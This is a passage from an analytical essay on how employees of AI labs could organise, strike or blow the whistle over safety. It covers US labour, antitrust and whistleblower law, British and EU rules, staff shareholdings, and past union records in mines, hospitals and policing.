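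Lab staff who hand out leaflets at lunch in favour of a whistleblower law are therefore probably protected. But the justices also said that some causes are too weakly connected with people's interests as employees to be protected, and the case concerned a newsletter, not a strike. In 2008 the NLRB's general counsel advised that a company could apply its ordinary attendance rules to employees who stopped work over a political issue the company had no power to resolve.

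The Board has also distinguished between danger to employees and danger to other people. In 2004 it ruled that the Act did not protect a call that nursing-home staff had made to a state hotline about excessive heat, because they were worried about the residents and not about their own conditions. The machinists in Baltimore had protection because they were cold themselves. An AI employee who fears for the public is much more like the nursing-home staff.

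Alexander accepts that fear of extinction probably doesn't count as a workplace issue because, as he understands the law, a general disaster counts only if it would damage working conditions more than everything else. But he argues that many safety issues are also workplace issues, including the size of the safety team and protection for whistleblowers. His best example is recursive self-improvement, since it would automate the jobs of AI researchers. For two centuries, employees have organised against losing their jobs to machines, and researchers who jointly asked their lab what it would do for the people it replaced would have a strong claim to protection.

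Employees running a political campaign can gain legal protection by also taking up their colleagues' working conditions, as a case against Amazon shows. Amazon fired Emily Cunningham and Maren Costa, two designers who had criticised its climate policies, after they spoke up for its warehouse staff early in the Covid pandemic. The NLRB found in 2021 that their complaint had merit. Amazon then settled by paying their lost wages, so there was no ruling on how far the law would have protected the climate campaign alone.

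The same connection matters when employees speak publicly. The NLRB's *Concerted Activity* tells employees that they may go together to a government agency or the media about problems at work, but that they can lose protection if they publicly disparage the company's products without linking the criticism to a labour dispute. In 1953 the Supreme Court let a television station fire technicians who had handed out leaflets calling its programmes second-rate, because the leaflets did not mention their contract dispute. Lab staff who announce that a model is dangerous take a similar risk. They would be safer saying that managers had cut the testing team from ten people to four and the remaining four could not do their jobs properly.

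### Strikes that can cost people their jobs

The NLRB's *NLRA and the Right to Strike* separates strikes by their purpose, timing and the strikers' conduct. An unfair labour practice is a breach of the NLRA, such as firing someone for organising.

| Kind of strike | Can the lab fire the strikers? | Can it replace them permanently? |
|---|---|---|
| For better pay or working conditions (an "economic" strike) | No | Usually |
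| Against the employer's unfair labour practice | No | No |
| For an aim too far removed from work | Yes | Yes |
| A sit-down strike, or repeated short strikes under one plan | Usually | Usually |
| In breach of a no-strike clause | Usually, unless it protests certain unfair labour practices | Usually |

A 1938 Supreme Court ruling gave employers the right to permanently replace economic strikers. Truthout reported that this right deters some unions from considering a strike. In 2016 the National Labor Relations Board narrowed it, holding that a company breaks the law if it hires permanent replacements for an improper purpose, according to the National Law Review. A later Board can reverse such a ruling.

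Strikers remain employees even if they are replaced, contrary to Alexander's claim that a company can fire them when the strike ends because their posts are full. Justia's *Labor Strikes & Workers' Legal Rights* explains that if they offer unconditionally to return, the company can call them back when there are openings. That may not help much in a shrinking industry, but a lab that is hiring hundreds of people a year should soon have openings.

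Staff who strike against an unfair labour practice are better protected, but only if the Board agrees that there was one, and they often have to decide whether to strike before they know how it will rule. If the Board disagrees, the company may be entitled to keep the workers who replaced them.

The law also protects open refusal less than a full strike, so employees who object to only part of their work would be legally safer if they stopped all of it. Someone who refuses capabilities work but keeps doing the rest of her job is taking part in a partial strike, which the Act generally does not protect even if colleagues join her. The Board reasons that employees can't stay on the payroll while choosing which of their duties to perform. The same applies to deliberately working slowly. A Columbia Law Review note, *Fair Responses to Unfair Labor Practices*, says that neither the Board nor the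 federal courts have extended protection to unconventional strikes over unfair labour practices.

Strikers must also take reasonable precautions against sudden damage to their employer's property. In 2023 the Supreme Court allowed a company to sue a union whose drivers had gone on strike with wet concrete in their trucks. Engineers who abandoned a training run without telling anyone how to shut it down might face a similar claim. Strikers therefore have a legal as well as an ethical reason to leave enough people at work to monitor the lab's agents.

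A union also may not call a strike to make one company stop doing business with another. For example, OpenAI's staff could not lawfully strike to make the company stop buying chips from Nvidia. A good motive does not make such a strike legal. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, American dockworkers refused to handle Soviet cargo, and in 1982 the Supreme Court ruled that this was an illegal boycott even though its purpose was political.

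### What recognition adds

Informal groups cannot make a company negotiate. If a union wins a secret ballot, the company must bargain with it in good faith over pay, hours and other conditions, but neither side has to agree to anything. Alexander says a union needs the support of a majority of workers, though in practice it needs a majority of those who vote. Professional employees can also refuse to share a bargaining unit with other staff, so researchers could organise separately from office assistants, for example.

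The duty to bargain covers less than the right to protest. In 1981 the Supreme Court held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, though it must bargain over what happens to the staff. A lab would probably argue that training a model is the same kind of basic business decision. The lab might still have to bargain over severance pay or retraining if the model replaced employees.

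Alexander expects AI staff to avoid formal recognition, partly because he thinks it restricts campaigns on issues unrelated to work. The restriction is weaker than he suggests, since the recognised union at the Texas paper mill won the right to campaign on national politics. A more serious drawback is that union contracts often forbid strikes while they are in force. Staff who signed such a contract would gain a formal say but could lose the right to strike when a dangerous model was ready.

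### Three demands

Suppose staff at an American lab are deciding whether to strike for the return of a dismissed safety researcher, for independent evaluators, or for an end to a training run.

Strikers have the strongest legal case when they want a colleague back, because the Act's definition of a labour dispute includes disputes over "tenure". If the company fired her for organising, they would also be protesting an unfair labour practice, and the lab could not permanently replace them. But an unfair dismissal is not necessarily an unfair labour practice. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 had campaigned about how models reason, which is not obviously a working condition, so the Act might have allowed their dismissal even if the company's stated reasons were pretexts. Colleagues could still have gone on strike for their return, but with a greater risk of losing their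 own jobs.

A strike for independent evaluators is harder to classify. Alexander lists auditing among the safety issues that are also workplace issues, but an evaluator who only tests a model for the public's benefit has little to do with the working conditions of the people who make it. The strike would be more likely to be protected if staff also demanded a written promise that nobody would be punished for answering an evaluator's questions, because discipline is plainly a working condition. They could also argue, if true, that outside testers would relieve an overworked team.

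Halting a training run is the aim with the least secure legal protection, because it concerns what the lab makes. Staff could say that the model would take their jobs, and the Act may well protect a strike for job security. But the lab could then settle the strike by guaranteeing their jobs and carry on training. If staff refused the offer because their real concern was extinction, the lab would have evidence that the strike was not about job security.

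Under the Labor Management Relations Act of 1947, people who stop work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions" at their place of employment are not on strike. A broken ventilation system in a paint shop can qualify, but the risk that a model will one day kill everyone almost certainly does not, because people would face that danger at home as well as at work.

### Agreements between labs, and between their staff

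If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by six months, the government could prosecute both companies, and their customers could sue. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal between rivals to produce less is a classic violation. Individuals can go to prison for up to ten years, and businesses can claim three times their losses.

The labs would say that they had slowed down to protect the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a society of engineers, which had argued that its ban on competitive bidding prevented cheap, dangerous buildings. The Court held that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not consider whether competition itself was harmful. Labs would face less legal risk if they jointly lobbied for a law that slowed everyone down, since antitrust law does not forbid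 genuine lobbying. Each lab can also slow down alone. The legality of a narrower agreement, such as a common safety test before release, would depend on how much it restricted competition and what benefits the labs could show.

Alexander proposes that staff make the agreements their employers cannot, because antitrust law treats unions more leniently. His example is staff at OpenAI and Anthropic jointly refusing to build a "looped transformer", a model whose reasoning is less readable. Unions need an exemption from antitrust law because any strike is an agreement to restrain trade in labour. Congress created one in 1914 and strengthened it in 1932. In 1941 the Supreme Court said the exemption applies as long as a union acts in its own interest and does not combine with "non-labor groups".

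Employees would probably lose the exemption if their chief executives secretly asked them to act. In the 1940s a New York electricians' union lost its exemption because it had joined local manufacturers and contractors in shutting out equipment from elsewhere. If Sam Altman and Dario Amodei encouraged their staff to demand the same pause, a court could treat the pact as a deal between their companies. Alexander admits that his example may be on the border of legality, and that a tacit understanding between the two men would make it worse.

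A pact made entirely by staff would have a better chance, but the outcome would be uncertain. The staff would argue that they were only withholding their own labour. A customer who had lost money might reply that they were restricting a product for the public's sake, not protecting their own pay or conditions. Both sides could draw on the Soviet cargo case. The boycott was illegal, but the Supreme Court held in a separate 1982 decision that the refusal to work could still be part of a "labor dispute" despite its political motive, so federal law limited judges' power to order the dockworkers back to work. That decision was about court orders, not antitrust damages.

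Share ownership adds to the doubt, because a court might ask whether people with millions of dollars in company stock were acting as workers or as owners. The presence of managers also adds to it, because an opponent could call them a non-labour group.

Alexander also imagines the two unions negotiating the beginnings of a pause and forcing it on both companies. That would be even riskier, because the companies would be signing an agreement that limited what they sold, and the exemption is narrower for deals between unions and employers. He expects any penalties to be weak. Prosecutors might be reluctant to charge engineers who wanted to prevent a catastrophe, but a business that lost $10 million could still claim $30 million in damages.

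### Reporting a danger alone

A lone employee who reports a danger usually has to rely on whistleblower law instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest AI models from retaliating against certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving particular dangers such as biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. The law also protects these employees when they report that a developer has broken SB 53. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and send the employee monthly updates on their response.

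Only people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents qualify for this protection. Of the three employees imagined earlier, the one who writes safety reports almost certainly does, the alignment researcher probably does, and the chip engineer probably does not. The employee must also report to a recipient the law recognises, such as the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. A post on X is not enough, so Jacob Coxon's thread would not have qualified even if he had worked on safety. An older California law protects almost any employee who reports a suspected breach of the law to the government or a manager, but much of what frightens lab staff is legal.

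Congress does not appear to have passed an equivalent for the whole country. Chuck Grassley, a Republican senator, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect staff who report serious dangers from AI even if no law had been broken. Existing federal law helps mainly when a safety problem also involves something the law already covers. For example, it would protect an employee who reported that a publicly traded lab had defrauded its shareholders by lying about a failed test.

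European Union whistleblower law has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Staff can go straight to the authorities. They can also go public if nobody takes appropriate action within a set period, usually three months, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises the most capable models, runs an anonymous reporting channel. An employee in San Francisco could use it, but European law might not protect her from being fired.

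Trade-secret law further limits what employees can disclose. Under a 2016 federal law, an employee is immune from trade-secret claims if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected breach of the law. This immunity does not cover disclosures to reporters or outside safety researchers. A model's architecture is one of a lab's most valuable secrets. An engineer worried about a looped transformer could describe it to her lawyer if she suspected that building it was illegal, but if she only thought it was dangerous, she might not be able to safely tell anyone outside the company.

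Companies also use contracts to keep people quiet. In 2023 the NLRB ruled that employers may not offer severance agreements that broadly forbid staff to criticise them or to reveal the agreement's terms, according to Open Casebook's *Protected Concerted Activity*. OpenAI's old exit agreements contained both restrictions. But the ruling does not normally protect supervisors, and it overturned two earlier Board decisions, so a future Board could overturn it too.

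Anonymity is hard to keep. Scott Alexander warns on Astral Codex Ten that companies check how often each employee opened a document before it leaked, since a person agonising over whether to disclose it tends to reread it. He adds that companies also suspect anyone who had already complained internally about the same problem. SB 53 encourages people to use internal channels, but an employee who does so and then speaks to a reporter is easier to identify. Alexander recommends that anyone considering a leak first talk to Psst, a non-profit that gives tech workers legal advice.

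### Google DeepMind and British law

DeepMind's London staff have fewer rights to walk out spontaneously. British law protects strikes that a union calls after a postal ballot and proper notice to the employer. The dispute must be wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, dismissals or the allocation of work. A strike to give staff the right to refuse military projects could qualify, because that right would change their terms of employment, but a strike meant only to change which foreign customers Google serves might not. British unions also cannot lawfully call strikes in support of workers at another employer, which would make it hard for DeepMind's staff to join Alexander's pact.

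If the Central Arbitration Committee orders Google to recognise the unions, the company will normally have to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The order by itself would not give staff a say in which contracts Google accepts, so the managers who say that a union cannot bargain over military contracts are partly right. But Google could choose to discuss more, and staff could still strike over other working conditions.

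British whistleblower law is broader than California's in one respect. It protects any worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and that it shows someone's health or safety is in danger or likely to be. The worker needn't have a safety role, and no contract can take this right away. In serious cases the law can also protect a worker who goes to the press. But in a case about legal obligations, an appeal tribunal once read "likely" to mean more probable than not. If judges applied that reading here, an employee who saw a 10% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone might fail the test, even though that is an extraordinary danger.

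### A lower price for acting

Whether the law protects an action doesn't settle whether an employee ought to take it. The Supreme Court thought the machinists' decision to go home was reasonable, but their protection did not depend on that, so the Act could also protect a strike that made AI more dangerous. An act also isn't wrong just because the law doesn't protect it. Legislators chose which disclosures to protect based on what they expected people to report, and few of them were considering the risk of human extinction.

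Legal protection changes how much a person stands to lose. Suppose a researcher thinks that joining a walkout carries a 20% chance of costing her $500,000, an expected loss of $100,000. If she could legally recover half of that money, her expected loss would fall to $50,000, and a walkout that was too great a sacrifice might become reasonable. She would also have less excuse for staying silent if she had always said she would object if she could afford to. Her supervisor may have the same fears but no such protection, so it would be unfair to judge them as if they faced the same risk.

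## Where labour organising and safety aims conflict

Legal protection makes it easier for staff to act together, whatever their aim. A union is accountable to its members, but a safety-minded employee also wants to protect people who will never join one. Anthropic's staff of about 5,300 are fewer than one in a million of the people AI could kill, but they reportedly own around 15% of the company, so they would bear around 15% of the loss if a slowdown cut its value.

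A union that served only its members' interests might reject a safety delay that would be well worth it for everyone else. The members' interests still overlap with the public's, because an AI that killed everyone would kill them and their children too. The conflict is sharper over smaller disasters. If someone used a model to poison a distant city's water supply, the victims would probably not include anyone from the lab.

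### When staff own the company

OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning share listings in September 2026. OpenAI put off listing that year, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Anthropic completed its listing on 20 November, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the Anthropic staff's combined holdings at $232 billion. That is an average of about $44 million each, though a few huge holdings probably raise the average well above what a typical employee has.

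Suppose a three-month delay would take 5% off the share price and lower the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point. The average holder would lose $2.2 million. Suppose also that she would pay $1 million to cut her own risk of death by that much, which is several times what American regulators assume people would pay. If she considered only herself, she would vote against the delay. If she valued the lives of her partner and two children as much as her own, the delay would be worth $4 million to her and she would vote for it. The delay would prevent 80 million deaths worldwide in expectation.

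The shares could also make staff bolder. Someone with $44 million can lose $2 million and still never need another job. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo's newsletter *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the possibility that newly rich staff would leave. But they can't sell everything at once. Employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35% after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. After that, most must fix the number, price and date of each sale in advance, and many must wait 60 days. If an employee sold all she could at both early opportunities, the value of her remaining 55% would still depend on the company's success. If she worries that the money is affecting her judgement, she could at least sell what the rules allow.

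Staff may also have more leverage over a listed company. Only about 6% of Anthropic's shares trade freely, and they fell the day after the listing as investors worried about insiders selling, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow*. News that fifty key researchers might stop work could hurt the price far more. But a secret strike plan could count as inside information, so anyone who sold shares before the announcement might be breaking the law.

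Shares also give employees votes. According to thezvi's reading of the company's prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake who help choose the board. A petition gives staff no such formal power. But employees would need the founders' agreement to use it, and they could use it to remove a check on the company as easily as to add one.

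### Would a majority vote to slow down?

Nobody has polled a lab's whole workforce on a pause. About 1,200 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", which did not ask for one. Even if all of them had worked at Anthropic, they would have been less than a quarter of its staff, though many people who agreed may not have signed. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that OpenAI staff had sided with Anthropic, their more regulation-friendly rival, in that year's elections. That suggests some support for regulation, but an employee can want stricter laws for every lab without wanting her own lab to pause.

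In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 staff, 300 want a delay, 200 want to go faster, and 500 care mainly about their jobs and pay. A ballot on the delay alone would probably fail. The union might then press for things that make AI more dangerous, such as moving computing power from safety research to product teams whose bonuses depend on sales. A recognised American union must also represent everyone in its bargaining unit fairly, including people who voted against it, so the 300 could not run it solely for their own cause.

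Managers already choose speed without asking anyone, so a union that votes for speed may change little. The vote could still do some harm by giving the company a new excuse, because a spokesperson could tell legislators that staff had voted and did not want a pause. Organisers can partly avoid this by choosing when to hold a vote. A ballot in the week after the Hugging Face attack might have gone differently from one in the week of a share sale. OpenAI's staff came closest to unanimity in November 2023, when the action they demanded also protected the value of their shares.

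Bargaining can also shift towards pay, because American law obliges employers to discuss it. In October 2026, hospice nurses at Allina Health, an American hospital group, reached a tentative first contract after two short strikes. They had campaigned partly for the care of dying patients, but Hospice News' *Hospice Nurses Reach Tentative Bargaining Agreement with Allina Health* (2026) lists only terms on pay and travel expenses, including an average pay rise of 10% in the first year. The full agreement is not public. The nurses said the changes would help to recruit and keep good staff, which would also help patients.

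Unions have sometimes won benefits for people outside their membership. After an eleven-day strike in 2019, Chicago's teachers got a promise of a nurse and a social worker in every school. Pupils gained from this, but so did the union, which represents school nurses and social workers. A lab's union might similarly find it easier to demand a larger safety team than a smaller training run.

### What unions have done for other people

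Some of the best evidence that unions make work safer comes from coal mines. In *Coal Mine Safety* (2013), Alison Morantz, a law professor at Stanford, compared unionised and non-union underground mines in the United States between 1993 and 2010. After allowing for differences such as size, she estimated that unionised mines had roughly 15% to 30% fewer traumatic injuries and 30% to 80% fewer deaths. They also reported more minor injuries, perhaps because unionised miners were less afraid to report them. Morantz could not assign unions to mines at random, and earlier research on the 1970s and 1980s had found no such benefit.

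A miner who reports a gas leak protects herself as well as her colleagues. The United Mine Workers of America served its members' interests when it helped make many mines safer, and also when it sued in 2015 to block the Clean Power Plan, a federal rule to cut emissions from power stations. The union expected the rule to destroy its members' jobs, while the government expected it to prevent up to 3,600 early deaths a year by 2030, nearly all among people who were not miners.

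Union members and people outside the union sometimes face the same hazard. Adam Dean, Atheendar Venkataramani and Simeon Kimmel studied 355 nursing homes in New York State during the first Covid wave in 2020. Residents' death rate from Covid was about 30% lower in homes where the health workers had a union. Those homes were also more likely to have certain protective equipment, which could protect residents by keeping carers from catching the virus and passing it on. The unionised homes may also have differed in other ways that the researchers could not measure.

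Unions can also protect members from the consequences of harming people. In 2003, Florida's highest court gave county sheriffs' deputies the right to bargain collectively, which city police already had. *Collective Bargaining Rights and Police Misconduct* (2022), by Dhammika Dharmapala, Richard McAdams and John Rappaport, compared the two groups before and after the ruling. Violent misconduct in the sheriffs' offices was afterwards about 40% higher than the trend among city police would have predicted. A likely explanation is that deputies had less reason to fear punishment, though one ruling in one state is limited evidence.

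Lab staff could face the same problem over dismissals. A contract that let the company fire people only for a good reason would have made OpenAI justify its treatment of Balesni, Korbak and Wang. The same contract would also help an engineer who had switched off a safety monitor to meet a deadline. She would have a union representative at her hearing, where nobody would represent the people she had endangered. American unions can drop a weak case if they do so fairly, so a lab's union could decide in advance not to contest the dismissal of anyone who had hidden a dangerous test result.

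Lab employees are a little like miners, because they would die too if AI caused human extinction. But miners see colleagues hurt every year and know which repairs would have prevented the injuries. An engineer at a lab may never see the disaster she fears during her career, while she gets a bonus every year for finishing on time.

### When safety staff strike alone

The people most likely to strike over safety may be the ones whose absence is most dangerous. In the earlier example, safety staff read the 200 most suspicious coding sessions by the lab's agents each day. If they struck for a week, 1,400 sessions would go unread while the agents kept working. Managers might feel little pressure to settle, because these staff earn the company no money and sometimes slow it down.

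Nurses have faced a conflict between striking and protecting patients for decades. *Do Strikes Kill?* (Gruber and Kleiner, 2012) compared patients at New York State hospitals where nurses went on strike between 1984 and 2004 with patients at other hospitals nearby. It estimated that patients admitted during a strike were about 18% more likely to die in hospital. Hospitals that hired replacement nurses did no better. Since 1974, American unions have had to give ten days' notice before striking at a hospital, so that managers can move patients or postpone operations. Allina's hospice nurses also limited the harm by striking for one day and later for seven, though staff who repeatedly hold short strikes can lose their legal protection.

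American law forbids air-traffic controllers to strike because they are federal employees. When about 13,000 walked out in August 1981, President Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them. The government kept planes flying by cutting the schedule to what supervisors, military controllers and the remaining staff could handle. If the people who check an AI lab's agents went on strike, the lab would not have to cut back in the same way, because the agents can write as much code with nobody checking them as they can with fifty people on duty.

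Safety staff could first demand that the lab never run more agents than its people can monitor. If the lab agreed, a later strike by those people would slow it down instead of leaving its agents unwatched. That would give managers a reason to settle, but also a reason to refuse the limit in the first place or to hand the monitoring to another model.

A striker's duty to the public depends on who is relying on her work during the strike. An employee who monitors AI agents as they run, like a nurse with patients on the ward, should arrange cover before she leaves. An alignment researcher whose project might make models safer in two years can stop work for a month with much less immediate danger. An employee who writes safety reports may be able to strike without increasing the risk, if the lab actually holds back the model until her report is finished.

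Alternatively, capabilities staff could strike while safety staff keep working and give part of their pay to the strike fund. This would stop capabilities work without interrupting safety work, but it requires the support of capabilities staff, who are less likely to be worried about safety. Supporters of a strike by safety staff might argue that it would at least alert the public. If a monitoring team walked out and explained why, customers and regulators would learn that nobody was watching the agents, but so would attackers.

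### The guards outside

On 2 September 2026, the union SEIU-United Service Workers West announced that security officers in California had authorised a strike. The officers guard many sites, including the offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The figure of 14,000 in headlines such as The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) is the number of officers the union represents, not the number who voted. Jones (2026), in *SF security guards for Big Tech authorize strike, demand living wage*, described about 80 guards and union representatives gathering in San Francisco to authorise the strike. Thousands walked out on 18 September, demanding a path to a $30 minimum wage, according to KQED's *Bay Area Security Workers Guarding Big Tech Offices Strike* (2026).

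The median security guard in California earned $20.09 an hour, compared with $28.16 for workers generally, according to Berkeley research cited in World Journal's *灣區科技巨頭保全明晨擬罷工 全加州1.4萬人最後協商*. Random Lengths News' *A Fight for Dignity* (2026) reported that, by the union's account, employers first offered 25 cents more in 2027 and then nothing for three years. By mid-September the offer was 65 cents over two years. An average Anthropic employee's shares are worth more than 1,000 times the annual wage of about $42,000 that a speaker at the union's press conference gave for a guard.

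Whether the guards count as AI workers depends on how the term is defined. They work for contractors such as Allied Universal and don't design or train models. Anthropic has no direct part in their pay talks, as TechRadar noted in *Anthropic staff told to work from home*. But they do count if the term covers anyone whose labour a lab depends on. In late August, Anthropic told its San Francisco staff to stay at home for two days because Allied had warned of a strike, although the union said it had not called one.

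Guards also do some safety work, since they help make AI hard to misuse. Tejinder Singh, who works nights at Google's Mountain View campus and sits on the union's bargaining committee, told World Journal that one or two guards sometimes cover 10 to 15 buildings. He said an intruder once got in during a shift change and stole laptops. A stolen laptop is unlikely to contain a leading model, but it may contain passwords that help a thief reach one. Turnover among California's guards was 91.6% in 2024, so many guards have had little time to learn who belongs inside. Better pay might make the models a little more secure, which would serve the public as well as the union's members.

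Guards would gain far more bargaining power if lab staff stopped work with them. In November 2026, about 250 watchmen at the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach reached a tentative deal just before a strike deadline. They made up about 2% of their union's workforce there, but employers expected thousands of dockworkers to honour their picket line, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Los Angeles, Long Beach port workers avoid strike with last-minute deal* (2026). The terms are not public, so outsiders can't tell how much the watchmen gained by threatening to strike. A lab is harder to shut with a picket line. Cargo has to pass through a port's gate, but engineers can write code at home, where nobody would see whether they had stopped work in support.

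Such an alliance could also change what the organisation asks for. If every guard and researcher in California had one vote, the 14,000 guards would easily outnumber Anthropic's staff, and wages would probably come before the design of the next model. It isn't clear how the guards would vote on a pause that might empty the buildings they protect. Researchers who wanted the guards' support would have to support them in return, and many people would find it odd if staff who say they are acting for all of humanity ignored the guards at their own offices, or workers further away. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* mentions content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour.

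### Causes that bring people in

Campaigners outside the labs also disagree about whether to take on more causes. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, told Transformer that a movement trying to address everyone's complaints could end up dropping extinction, the danger he thinks it should focus on. Alex McCoy of the campaign group Humans First replied that Congress will legislate on AI anyway, and that whoever organises will shape the law. A poll by the research group Seismic found that extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI, so Transformer suggests that campaigners may need allies to get it onto the agenda.

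Inside a lab, the automation of researchers' own jobs seems the easiest labour issue to add to a safety campaign. Alexander thinks it would be popular enough to attract colleagues who don't worry about alignment. But on thezvi's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic makes recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan and warns that it will lose to its rivals without it, so an employee with valuable shares might get richer by being automated. The issue would probably appeal more to recent recruits, who have fewer shares and more of their careers ahead of them.

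Military contracts already draw workers into organising. Joshua Carroll, a product manager at Google, kept politics out of the office until the war in Gaza and then joined the Tech Workers Coalition, according to KQED's *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions* (2026). But some people who fear AI also want their country's armed forces to have the best AI. Suppose that in the imaginary lab of 1,000, opposing a military contract brings in 150 new supporters and drives away 50 of the original 300, so the campaign grows to 400. If managers then cancel the contract, the 150 may leave the campaign, and only 250 people would remain to argue for the delay.

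A safety campaign that also opposes layoffs risks dividing its members, because a lab that trains fewer models may need fewer people. Staff who joined to protect their jobs could end up opposing the slowdown that others joined to achieve. Organisers could look for demands that would help both groups even if managers granted nothing else. For example, the right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which DeepMind's organisers want, would protect both an engineer who objects to working on a weapon and one who objects to working on a model whose reasoning people can't read.

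### Union, council or association

Staff could organise as a recognised union, an informal council open to everyone, or an association only for people who fear catastrophe.

| Design | Who decides | Main strength | How safety could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognised union | A majority of members, within a duty to represent the whole unit fairly | The company must bargain over pay and conditions | The majority prefers money or speed, or a contract bans strikes |
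| Informal staff council | Whoever takes part | It can act quickly and raise any subject | The company can ignore it, and the best-known people dominate |
| Safety-only association | People who accept its aims | Nobody else can vote its aims away | It is small, and its own strikes may stop the wrong work |

Informal pressure has achieved the most so far. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Staff also said they had helped move the company from resisting state regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and an independent auditing bill in California. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, and Curi's sources said executives were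 also adapting to a political backlash. All these changes cost far less than delaying a model would.

A council led by famous researchers would also answer to very few people, whereas a union at least holds elections. One source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that they had "neutered" OpenAI in Washington. Anyone who objects to a few executives deciding humanity's future has some reason to worry about a few dozen scientists deciding it, even careful ones.

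A safety-only association would keep to its purpose most reliably. It could admit current and former employees of several labs and help members who lost their jobs. But safety researchers also have a professional interest in getting more jobs and computing power for their field, including for projects that mainly help the lab release models sooner. An association that admitted only safety researchers would also exclude the capabilities staff whose refusal could slow a lab down.

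The association could decide what a safe release requires, and the union or council, with its larger membership, could press for it. The union or council could hold a separate ballot on each safety demand, so that managers could not get the demand dropped by offering a pay rise. It could also require its leaders to disclose their shares and give a seat to someone from outside the industry to represent the public. Members could repeal any of these rules by a majority vote, so the rules would be most at risk when members stood to lose by keeping them.
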